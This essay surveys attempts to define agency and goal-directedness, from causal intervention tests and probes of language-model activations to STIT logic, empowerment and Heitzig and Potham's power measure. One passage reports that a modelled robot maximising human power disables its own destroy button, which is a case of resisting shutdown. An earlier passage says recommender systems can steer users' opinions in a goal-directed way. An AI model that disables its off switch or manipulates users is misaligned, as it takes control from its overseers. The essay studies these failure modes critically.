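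The method can still correct mistakes about real designs. Content-recommendation systems may push people toward extreme views because those views make people easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, which seemed to remove its incentive to change those opinions. But if the designers built that model from past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions and therefore the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, on this reading of the proposal, the system does influence people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

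### What the observer has to decide first

The labels depend on which variables the observer includes. If she leaves the cheese out of her model, the mouse still responds to changes in the ice, but the model has no variable downstream of the mouse's position. The procedure then labels position as the utility, as if the mouse simply liked being on the right. Kenton and colleagues accept this and call the choice of variables a frame.

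The observer also has to say which variables are mechanisms, because the procedure takes that division as given. Suppose the ice is very slippery only on some days, and a sign shows the mouse which. If she treats the slipperiness as a mechanism, she will see the mouse change its decision rule from day to day, but if she treats it as an ordinary variable, she will see a single rule, "left on slippery days and right on the others", and will need to vary something else before she can call the mouse an agent.

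Counting agents is difficult too. If a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. Some learning programs consist of an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward they will bring. Such a program contains two agents in a detailed model but one in a coarser model, and Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

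Finally, the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer. It draws an arrow if the decision rule changes at all, so a mouse that adapts to every change in its grid gets the same label as one that adapts to a single change. The maximum entropy score from the previous section is a matter of degree, but it does not test whether the mouse would adapt.

### Systems that have stopped adapting

The rewired thermostat does not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known that it would control an air conditioner. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat programs trained by reward in the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally would not adapt.

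Evolution can fill the same role as a designer. If lamps led the sponge larva away from the reef and it kept swimming toward them, the larva alone would fail the test, although natural selection might eventually produce larvae that avoided light.

If the creation process counts, inner structure cannot settle whether something is an agent. Two thermostats could be identical even though an engineer built one and an accident in a scrapyard produced the other. Only the engineer's belongs to a larger system that would have adapted. Leaving out the creation process treats the two thermostats alike, but it also rules out a chess program that has finished learning as an agent. If someone changed the way knights move, the program would go on choosing moves suited to the old rules. Yet most people would say that it tries to win, and its opponents would do well to assume so.

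A system can change its behaviour even when its settings are frozen. For example, a language model whose weights no longer change may read in its instructions that "left" now moves it right, and choose its moves accordingly. As with the sign on the ice, the question is whether this is a new policy or the old policy taking account of the instructions.

### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider only how a machine works, not how it came about. They assume that the observer knows exactly how the machine's internal state changes, which they admit is a strong assumption. They ask whether attributing beliefs and goals to the machine is consistent with what happens inside it, whereas Dennett asks whether the attribution improves predictions.

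The machine receives inputs, moves from one internal state to another, and produces an output that depends only on its current state. An observer interprets the machine by matching each internal state with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible condition of a hidden world. She also specifies how that world changes and what inputs it sends in response to the machine's actions, and how much reward each action earns in each condition of the world. A decision problem with these elements is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

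The reading must meet two conditions. First, when the machine receives an input, it must move to a state whose matched belief follows from the old belief and the input by Bayes' rule. Second, in every state, it must output the action with the highest expected total reward under the belief matched to that state. Later rewards count for less in this total.

A made-up mechanical mouse meets both. The cheese is on either the left or the right and never moves, and each sniff indicates the correct side with probability 0.8. The mouse has a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one when a sniff indicates right, and goes down by one when it indicates left. After each sniff, the mouse points right if the counter is above 0 and left otherwise.

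An observer can read 0, 1 and 2 as beliefs that the cheese is on the right with probability 50, 80 and about 94 per cent. Each sniff to the right multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, as Bayes' rule requires. If pointing to the cheese earns a reward of 1, the mouse always takes the best action.

This interpretation fails if the mouse's counter cannot go above 3. At 3, one more sniff to the right should raise the probability from 98.5 to 99.6 per cent, but the mouse's state does not change. Every real counter has a maximum, and Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition leaves out approximate reasoning.

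The hidden world is part of the observer's interpretation and need not resemble the real one. A counting mouse in a room without cheese still satisfies the definition, so it can be an agent with a false belief. The definition therefore solves the problem of the mouse that methodically searches an empty grid, which scored zero on the maximum entropy measure. It also lets an observer treat a rewired thermostat as an agent that is wrong about its wiring, whereas Kenton and colleagues would say the thermostat is not an agent.

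The two conditions rule out particular readings of a machine, but few machines fail them under every reading. For any deterministic machine, an observer can imagine a hidden world whose state always matches the machine's internal state. She can then assign a reward of 1 to whatever output the machine gives in that state and 0 to every other output. Under this reading, the machine always has correct beliefs about the hidden world and acts optimally in it, so a vending machine meets both conditions, as does the mouse whose counter stops at 3.

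McGregor and colleagues, including Virgo, reached a similar result for outward behaviour. Looking inside the machine has not removed the difficulty, because the observer still needs a reason to prefer one reading to another. Biehl and Virgo do not claim otherwise, since they apply the word "agent" to a machine paired with a reading, not to the machine alone. Their account also covers the attribution of goals but leaves out desires.

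### Looking for goals in neural networks

An engineer might hope to find a system's goal by looking inside it, rather than inventing one that fits its behaviour. A common tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise something about a neural network from the numbers its units produce as it works (its activations).

In an early attempt, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare two ways of producing a policy, such as picking one at random and picking one that is nearly the best for a randomly chosen reward. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability that the second method produces it divided by the probability that the first does. They estimate this ratio by training a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If the two methods are equally common and the classifier gives a policy an 80 per cent chance of having come from the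 second, its goal-directedness is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

They also compare ordinary rewards with sparse ones, which are close to zero almost everywhere. Doing well with sparse rewards should require looking further ahead, so they count policies suited to such rewards as more goal-directed.

To apply this to language models, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, while others were trained sparsely, with feedback on one token chosen at random. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations, then tested it on copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems. The classifier assigned the highest probability of sparse training to copies with feedback on one token, a lower probability to those with feedback on ten, and the lowest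 to those with feedback on every token.

The classifier had therefore learned something that generalized to new data, but this was probably not goal-directedness. Reaching a distant reward requires planning, whereas training a model on one token of a solution just gives it less feedback. All the copies were learning to produce the same kind of text, so the result shows how a model was trained rather than which goal it has. Xu and Rivera call the work preliminary and describe their definition as agnostic about the agent's internal structure.

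In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach because two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe trained on some systems may fail on others. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, the probes did no better than chance.

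This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used activations rather than weights. Weights can be much harder to interpret, because shuffling the units within a layer of a multilayer network, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. A network that sorts points into two groups also may not have a goal for a probe to find.

A better argument from Rajcic and Søgaard is that a goal may depend partly on the system's surroundings. Suppose a mouse has only encountered yellow cheese and finds it by looking for anything yellow. Its internal workings might contain nothing about cheese. Examining them would show that the mouse responds to yellow, but we would still have to decide whether to call cheese its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task without needing to represent a particular goal.

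### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine probes with tests of behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from open floors to mazes. There were ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

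The model chose an optimal move 100 per cent of the time on open floors and 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to an accidental feature of the layout.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

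They then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it began to reason about its move. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. This allowed Arghal and colleagues to ask whether a mistaken move made sense on the grid as the model apparently represented it. They worked out the best moves on both the real grid and the reconstructed one:

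| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the reconstructed grid | Mistakes that were best on the reconstructed grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the mistakes would have been correct moves on the reconstructed grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some of these moves must fit the reconstructed grid by luck, because a wrong move will sometimes be right on a grid that misplaces the goal.

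The real grid also fits the model's moves at least as well as the reconstructed one at every size. If the probe had captured the beliefs the model acted on, the reconstruction should have fitted better. Arghal and colleagues reply that the probe's maps are blurred and that reducing each to a single goal location loses information. When they allowed several candidate locations, the reconstruction fitted better than the real grid, but having more locations also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

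Another probe tried to predict the model's next moves from its activations. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. At best, it predicted five moves in a row only 7.3 per cent of the time, but guessing would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time. The activations therefore contain some information about a plan.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. If the activations the probe had read were guiding the model, its moves should have changed, but they did not when the researchers altered one layer at the places where the probe had found the map. Altering every layer at once had an effect, but only when they did so at the tokens describing the grid or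 at the token just before the move. Arghal and colleagues accept that they have not established a causal link between the map and the moves.

The researchers also knew the goal from the start, because they had put it in the prompt. Finding a representation of a known goal is easier than discovering an unknown goal, which is what someone worried about a dangerous system would need to do.

### Agency as a kind of architecture

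Chai and Railton define an agent as a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency, rather than by looking for a stored goal. They list seven capacities, from representation to autonomy, and call these a functional kind because together they enable a system to pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency because its response to a stimulus is fixed, while a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room has rather more.

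This account allows for degrees of agency. It also doesn't require agents to have the same internal workings, so it avoids the objection that different mechanisms can serve the same goal. And it explains why one language model can be part of systems with very different amounts of agency. A model that only answers questions has little agency, but it has more if engineers connect it to tools and let it gather information, make plans and check the results.

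The account is less useful as a precise definition. It describes goal-directedness as the capacity to have or acquire goals and to use internal resources to achieve them, which presupposes that we can already recognise a goal. An engineer with a complete wiring diagram of the vacuum cleaner would still need to know what makes one setting a goal and another just a setting. Kenton and colleagues propose changing the effects of the machine's actions and observing which outcomes it adjusts its behaviour to preserve, but this requires an experiment and can't be done from the diagram alone.

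### Whose goal is it?

If better probes found a goal inside a system, and altering that goal changed the system's behaviour in the expected way, that would be good evidence that the goal was more than a convenient description, though it would not show that the goal was authentic.

The second Mara, who has an implanted wish to gamble, would pass every test in this section because that wish works like any other desire. If the casino moved across town, she would change her route, so she adapts when the effects of her actions change. An observer could read her brain states as beliefs about the odds, and might well use a probe to find her wish to gamble and show that it causes her to go out in the evening.

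Inner evidence might help more with the first Mara, who gambles but says she wants to stop. We can't tell from her behaviour alone whether she means it. A brain scan might reveal a real wish to stop that the wish to gamble usually overrides. But both wishes would then be in her brain, and we could not tell from their positions or strengths which one is her authentic desire.

The language model on the grid raises a similar puzzle. It got the goal square from its prompt and probably got its attraction to keys from its training. One could call the goal square its real goal because that was its task, or call the attraction to keys more truly its own because it came with the model. The activations don't show which description is right. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most goals of AI systems from outside, but they do not think agency requires this, and they count such systems as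 agents anyway.

A goal's origin seems more promising to examine, and the test for adaptation applies there too. If the person who implanted Mara's wish works for the casino, and would have made her want to bet on horses if he had worked for a racetrack, then her desire adapts to his interests. This suggests that the goal is really his. But a mother who teaches her daughter to love the violin might have taught her the piano if they had owned one, and few people would conclude that the daughter's love of music belongs to her mother.

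## Can agency be defined as power over outcomes?

Nothing in the second Mara's behaviour or brain shows whether her wish to gamble is her own. Some accounts of agency avoid this question by defining agency as power over what happens. An observer can measure that power by asking what the agent could bring about, whatever it wants.

### Seeing to it that

Since the 1980s, philosophical logicians including Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and John Horty have developed STIT ("seeing to it that"), a logic of sentences such as "Mr Jones sees to it that the lawn is green". STIT represents time as a tree in which each moment has one past and several possible futures. A complete path through the tree is called a history. An agent's options at a moment divide the histories passing through that moment into groups called choice cells. The agent chooses a cell, and other agents and chance determine which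 history in that cell comes about. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) accordingly treats agency as the ability to restrict the set of possible histories.

Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) give the exact conditions in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*. At a given moment and on a given history, an agent deliberately sees to it that something is true if it is true on every history in the chosen cell and false on at least one history through that moment. The first condition means that the choice guarantees the outcome, and the second means that the outcome might not have happened. Without the second condition, Mr Jones would count as seeing to everything that was going to happen anyway, such as tomorrow's sunrise.

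Suppose Mr Jones and his neighbour decide at the same moment whether to water Mr Jones's lawn. Water from either of them is certain to turn it green, and without water it goes brown. The tree has four branches:

| History | Mr Jones | Neighbour | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | waters | waters | green |
| 2 | waters | does nothing | green |
| 3 | does nothing | waters | green |
| 4 | does nothing | does nothing | brown |

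Mr Jones's choice cells are histories 1 and 2, if he waters, and histories 3 and 4, if he does not. On history 2 he sees to it that the lawn is green, because it is green on both histories in his cell and brown on history 4. On history 3 the lawn is also green, but he has not seen to it, because his choice left history 4 open. On history 1 both agents see to it that the lawn is green. On history 4 neither has seen to it that the lawn is brown, because the other might still have watered, and only their two choices together guarantee a brown lawn.

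The independence of agents requires every choice Mr Jones could make to be compatible with every choice his neighbour could make. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) explains this as a rule that nobody can stop anyone else from making an available choice at the moment of choosing. To keep Mr Jones from watering, the neighbour has to lock the tap beforehand, which changes the choices Mr Jones has later.

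STIT gives a better answer than some earlier definitions for the gardener whose neighbour stands by, ready to water the lawn if he does not. The neighbour might break his word, so there is a history in which the lawn goes brown, and the gardener therefore sees to it that the lawn is green. If the backup is an automatic sprinkler that cannot fail, there is no such history, so the gardener does not see to it that the lawn is green.

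However, the tree contains no reasons. In the example of the woman who turns on a light and alerts a burglar, suppose the burglar notices on every history in which she turns it on. She then sees to it that he is alerted in the same sense that she sees to it that the room is lit, even though she doesn't know he is there. Logicians have to add something to the tree to judge choices as well as describe them. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* adds a set of ideal worlds for each agent. At least one available choice must lead only to ideal worlds, and that choice is obligatory. A logician could similarly mark the worlds an agent wants, but would need some other source to know which ones those are.

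STIT describes precisely what an agent settles, but it also takes for granted which things are agents. Balbiani and colleagues begin with a list of agents and a function that gives each its choice cells. Their conditions allow an observer to add a tossed coin to the list, with one cell for heads and another for tails. The coin would then see to it that it landed heads. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) works with a single moment of choice, as in the table above, and its model also includes the division into cells from the start.

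### Measuring influence in bits

A surgeon whose operation cures nine patients in ten never sees to it that a patient recovers, because she cannot guarantee it. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that comes in degrees, which they called empowerment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, describe it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the states that result. Channel capacity, a term from information theory, is the largest amount of information that an input can carry into an output. To calculate it, an observer considers every way of mixing the available actions and takes the highest value of this difference:

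information carried = uncertainty about the resulting state − uncertainty left after learning the action

The unit is the bit, and k equally likely states amount to log₂ k bits of uncertainty.

A woman stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If she picks a door at random, an observer starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up. Learning which door she picked removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits.

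Now suppose two of the doors open into the same room. If she used all four equally often, she would end up in that room half the time, and her actions would carry 1.5 bits. She can raise this to the maximum, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, by using each of those two doors a sixth of the time and each of the others a third of the time, so that all three rooms are equally likely.

Actions give an agent less empowerment when their effects are less predictable. Suppose a switch turns a lamp on or off as a woman intends nine times in ten, and otherwise does the opposite. If she uses both positions equally often, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. After learning which position she chose, the observer still has 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47 bits, so her empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits. A switch that works half the time gives her no empowerment. One that always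 does the opposite gives her a full bit, because its effects are as predictable as those of a switch that always works.

The measure doesn't account for how much the differences between outcomes matter. If the four rooms differ only in their wallpaper, the woman still has 2 bits. A prisoner with two doors, one leading to the street and the other back to his cell, has 1 bit, so by this measure he has half as much power as she does.

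An observer who finds this absurd can stop recording the wallpaper, and the woman's 2 bits fall to 0. But the observer has then judged that wallpaper does not matter, and the measure was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary. The same problem arises at the roulette table. Mara can put her chips on any of 37 numbers, so she has log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits of influence over where the chips are and none over where the ball lands. Whether she counts as powerful at the table depends on which of these the observer includes in the state.

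Calculating empowerment also requires specifying which events count as actions. A thermostat that can switch a heater on or off may have one full bit of influence over the room's temperature, and a device that switched the same heater at random would have the same capacity. This is reasonable for a measure of influence, but it means that empowerment cannot be used to distinguish an agent from a piece of equipment.

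### Which freedoms count?

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be. Sen and Nussbaum call these doings and beings functionings. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) turn the approach into a formal model of what it would take for an AI system to assist someone.

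In their model, a person has resources, such as money or a house, and personal characteristics, such as strong legs, and lives under certain social conditions. How she uses her resources, together with her characteristics and social conditions, determines which functionings she achieves. A two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but the same house may become unsafe as she ages. Her freedom is the set of all combinations of functionings she could achieve by choosing among her available resources and ways of using them.

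So far this resembles empowerment, with functionings in place of states. London and Heidari depart from it by restricting the functionings to those "relevant to some plausible life plan" that the person might adopt. They object to an earlier model of assistance, in which a robot helps a person reach whatever goal she sets, partly because help with a trivial goal would count as assistance. Their restriction deals with the wallpaper example, but somebody has to judge which life plans are plausible and what is relevant to them. Observers might disagree, for example, about whether a life of nightly gambling is a plausible plan for Mara or one that nobody has reason to value.

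London and Heidari openly accept this, since they want ethical judgements to shape the design of a system from the start. They also decline to measure everything in a person's life on one scale of value, because that would imply that any part of it may be traded for any other. As a result, comparing the sets does not always show who has more freedom. If one woman can do everything another can and more, she is clearly freer. But if one can travel but not study, and the other can study but not travel, ranking their freedom requires a judgement about the importance of travel and study.

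Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, define agency numerically. They worry that an AI system built to satisfy people's intentions could learn to change those intentions, perhaps by making people simpler and easier to please, so they want designers to protect agency separately. They define a person's agency as the sum of the values of the goals that will be open to her in future. Each goal's value reflects both its contribution to her long-term well-being and her capacity to achieve it.

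Suppose a woman's agency is the sum of the values of her goals, with her studies at 5, her friendships at 4 and travel at 3, for a total of 12. An AI assistant recommends a job abroad that would raise the value of travel to 9 but end the friendships. Her agency would then be 5 + 0 + 9 = 14, so the recommendation counts as an improvement. Mitelut and colleagues notice that a sum lets a large gain in one goal offset the complete loss of another, so they multiply the value of any goal that declines by a penalty factor, which can differ from goal to goal.

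As written, the penalty doesn't solve the problem. With a factor of 0.5, the lost friendships contribute half of 0, which is still 0, so the total remains 14. If the friendships had only slipped from 4 to 3.8, the factor would have cut their contribution to 1.9. The formula therefore adds a penalty for a slight decline but none for a total loss. Subtracting the size of the drop a second time would be better, since it gives 14 − 4 = 10, which counts against the job. Someone would still have to decide how heavily each loss should count.

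The definition depends on value judgements at two further points. It admits only goals that promote well-being, and it needs a function that scores them. Mitelut and colleagues suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a working definition of well-being, and they think AI systems will increasingly have to do the scoring, because people cannot foresee the effects of complicated actions. They have good reason not to rely on what people say they want if the system being judged can change it. But their definition replaces a theory of authentic desire with a theory of well-being, and philosophers disagree about that too. If gambling is bad for people, then under this definition none of the three women in the casino loses agency when she loses the ability to gamble, including the one who simply enjoys it.

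### Power to reach many possible goals

Heitzig and Potham try to avoid judging goals at all. They measure a person's power by how many different goals she could attain. Their first version appeared in Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which proposes that AI systems should aim to increase human power and share it out fairly. A goal here is any set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about. For each one, the AI system, which they call the robot, estimates the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it. In the 2026 version, goals that take longer to reach count for less. Leaving that discount aside, the measure is:

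power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (probability of attaining the goal)²

Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice for the exponent, but they require only that it be greater than 1, so that two certain options are worth more than two gambles. The woman with four doors to four rooms again has 2 bits. With the unreliable switch, she can get the lamp on with probability 0.9 or off with probability 0.9, which gives log₂(0.81 + 0.81) = 0.70 bits.

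Unlike empowerment, this measure allows for people's mistakes. Suppose someone chooses from a menu and is about 20 times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular other item. With 19 items she gets the right one 53 per cent of the time and has 2.4 bits of power, but with 100 items these figures fall to 17 per cent and 1.5 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding items, but one that maximised this measure would stop at about 19.

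It also distinguishes two of the gamblers without relying on which of their desires is authentic. Suppose the first Mara, who says she wants to stop, stays at home on only one in five of the evenings when she resolves to. Her two possible goals are an evening at the casino, which she can attain with certainty, and an evening at home, which she attains with probability 0.2, so her power is log₂(1 + 0.04) ≈ 0.06 bits. The woman who likes gambling has one bit because she could stay at home if she chose to. The second Mara also has one bit, because her implanted wish leaves her just as able to carry out a different one. Empowerment would be one bit for all three women if going to the casino and staying at home were both treated as actions open to each of them.

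Combining the power of several people requires further decisions. Heitzig and Potham want to protect those with the least power. At the setting they chose in 2025, taking away someone's last choice between two options outweighs any gain to another person who already has such a choice. They call the settings normative parameters and discuss what each one favours.

### Does averaging over goals avoid the question?

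The argument for this approach is that the robot never needs to know what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham point out that people's goals change and that behaviour may not reveal them. A robot that makes many possible goals easier to attain should usually help people reach the goals they actually have.

A 2025 experiment tested this on a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and the square she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square she wanted, so it treated every open square as a possible goal and learned by trial and error to increase her power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

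The measure can also make the robot cautious. In an example from the 2026 paper, a person tells the robot to do A or B but gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If the robot obeys at once, the discounted probability of attaining each goal is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the delays and failed confirmations outweigh the benefit of checking again. The robot therefore asks once, without any estimate of whether A or B is better.

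In the grid, unlocking the door makes more squares reachable and puts none out of reach. An action that helps with some goals and hinders none increases power however the observer weights the goals, so she doesn't need to know which goal the agent actually has. The defence therefore succeeds for many ordinary kinds of help, such as curing an illness or teaching someone to read.

Defining agency as power over outcomes does not settle cases where some goals become easier and others harder. Suppose a robot can either clear the road from a woman's house to the hospital or mend her radio, which has eight settings, and it measures her power as log₂ of the number of goals she can reach. If an observer lists only being at home and being at the hospital as possible goals, clearing the road gives her log₂ 2 = 1 bit and mending the radio gives her log₂ 1 = 0. If the observer also distinguishes the radio's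 settings, mending it gives her log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the robot leaves the road blocked. The robot's choice changes with the observer's list of goals, even though the woman's circumstances and wishes stay the same.

In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham concede that the measure may be distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest treating each possible state of the world as one goal, which avoids a separate list of goals. But in 2025 they had rejected single states as goals, partly because the measure would then behave badly when someone described the world in more detail. The radio's settings are details of that kind. Their suggestion still requires a choice, but of which states to list instead of which goals. In the 2026 conclusion, they name both the level of detail and the choice of goals as places where the system could go wrong.

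Counting every goal equally is itself a way of weighting them. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot could start with equal weights and then learn which goals a person is more likely to have, which would make it more like an ordinary assistant. Equal weights require no knowledge of the person's actual goals, but they can still lead the robot to act against those goals.

This is clearest when someone wants fewer options. Suppose the first Mara asks the casino to ban her. Once it does, she can certainly stay at home but cannot gamble, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, down from 0.06. A robot that counted both goals equally would advise against the ban. If it counted evenings at home twice as much as evenings at the casino, the ban would raise the sum inside the logarithm from 1.08 to 2, and the robot would recommend it. The robot can't choose between these weightings without some view about what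 Mara wants or what is good for her.

A similar problem arises with the robot's own off switch. Heitzig and Potham model a robot with one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. They find that under most settings the robot disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive the person of the robot's help. That may be wise if she is likely to press the button by accident. But if she has thought about it and wants the robot gone, disabling the button increases her power as the model measures it while preventing her from getting what she wants.

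### Capacities without a goal

A more modest proposal describes an agent's capacities separately and leaves the goal unspecified. The essay *Decomposing Agency* lists four features that agents generally have: goals, the capacity to act in the world, awareness of their situation, and the capacity to plan. It describes planning capacity as a function that takes a situation and a goal and returns an action likely to achieve that goal. Google Maps has some of this capacity for journeys, and can plan a route to a casino or away from it without preferring either.

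Different people and things can supply the features of agency. A client may set the goal and act on it while an adviser makes the plan. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies the awareness, the planning and the action, but works toward what the patient would have wanted. These examples support the claim in *Decomposing Agency* that a system could provide useful plans without having goals of its own in any meaningful sense. The essay allows that this may be hard in practice, since developers who build a strong general planner might accidentally give it goals too.

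So several parts of agency can be defined without mentioning desires. But *Decomposing Agency* holds that any effective agent must have all four features in some form, and it explains goals as things the agent acts to achieve, meaning that the agent intends the world to be different. This explains agency in terms of intention, so it can't define agency from scratch.

The power measure has the same gap. To use it, the robot needs a model of how a person would act given each goal she might have, which Heitzig and Potham take as given. Anyone who builds such a model by watching people has to work out what they were trying to do. In Mara's case, one evening in five came from counting the evenings when she had resolved to stay at home. An observer who saw her leave for the casino every night, and heard her say each morning that she had meant to stay in, would have to decide whether to believe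 her before counting.

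## What makes an action intentional?

In Davidson's theory, people act intentionally when a desire and a belief make sense of what they do and also cause it. He included causation because people often have good reasons that they don't act on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, Larry goes to the barber, where he believes he can get two things he wants, a haircut and a bottle of cream soda. Either desire would make sense of the trip. If he went for the haircut and not the soda, Davidson thought, it must be because his desire for a haircut caused him to go and his desire for soda did not.

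Notes from the University of Notre Dame, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, add that the desire and belief must cause the act "in the right way". The difficulty is explaining what "the right way" is.

### A climber lets go

Davidson described a case that shows why those words are necessary. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement and would make sense of it, but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally.

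Something unexpected can also happen between the action and its outcome. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally and caused the death he wanted, but it would be odd to say that he killed the victim intentionally. Philosophers call the routes from desire to outcome in these cases deviant causal chains.

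Davidson did not think anyone could say in general which routes are the right ones. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, quotes him as saying that he "despair[s] of spelling out" the right routes, and explains why. If the list of conditions were complete, anyone who had a certain desire and belief and met the conditions would always perform a certain type of intentional action. That would be an exceptionless law connecting mental states with bodily movements, and Davidson held that there are no such laws. We attribute beliefs and desires to a person by trying to make sense of her as a whole, but physics doesn't describe her body that way, and too many things can interfere between a desire and an act for anyone to list them all.

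This argument may require too much of a definition. A definition only has to distinguish intentional from unintentional movements that have already occurred, whereas a law has to state when an intentional action will occur. We might be able to say why the climber's movement was not intentional without being able to predict when a climber will let go.

One later proposal replaces the desire and belief with an intention. It correctly implies that the climber in the original story doesn't let go intentionally, since he only wants to be rid of his companion and hasn't decided to do anything about it. Keil points out that the proposal fails if the story is changed slightly. If the climber does form the intention to let go, and this unnerves him so much that he loses control of his hands, the intention causes the movement, but he still doesn't let go intentionally.

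The philosopher Myles Brand tried to exclude this version by requiring that nothing come between the intention and the start of the bodily process. Keil replies that this rules out too much, since people often act intentionally even when there is a gap between the two.

Others require the person to guide the movement while it is happening. If the rope turned out to be sticky, a climber who was letting go on purpose would open his hands differently, but an unnerved climber would not. Guidance seems to be what the unnerved climber lacks. Keil objects that a causal theory is supposed to explain what it is to control one's movements, so it can't mention control without explaining it. He also thinks Davidson's theory can't use facts about what the climber would have done on a stickier rope, because it refers only to the events that actually caused the movement. This second objection is a problem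 for Davidson's version of the theory, but not for accounts that allow such facts, including the formal definitions of intention, which depend on them.

### If the outcome were guaranteed

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that a person intends an outcome if she would not have acted as she did had her action made no difference to it. They assume that she has a utility function, assigns probabilities to various causal models, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. She intends to affect a set of outcomes by doing something if two conditions hold:

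1. If those outcomes were fixed as her action would have left them, some alternative action would be at least as good for her.
2. No smaller set of outcomes meets the first condition.

She intends to affect a single outcome if it belongs to a set that meets both.

Suppose a woman takes a drug for a headache. Relief is worth 10 to her, the drowsiness the drug causes is worth −2, and taking the drug costs 1. Her only alternative is not to take it.

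| What is guaranteed | Taking the drug | Not taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 | 0 |
| Relief | 7 | 10 |
| Drowsiness | 7 | −2 |
| Relief and drowsiness | 7 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

If relief were guaranteed, she would do better not to take the drug (10 versus 7), so she intended the relief. If drowsiness were guaranteed, she would still take the drug (7 versus −2), so she did not intend to become drowsy. The last row shows why the second condition is needed. Relief and drowsiness together also meet the first condition, but only because relief meets it on its own. Without the second condition, drowsiness would count as intended because it belongs to that larger set.

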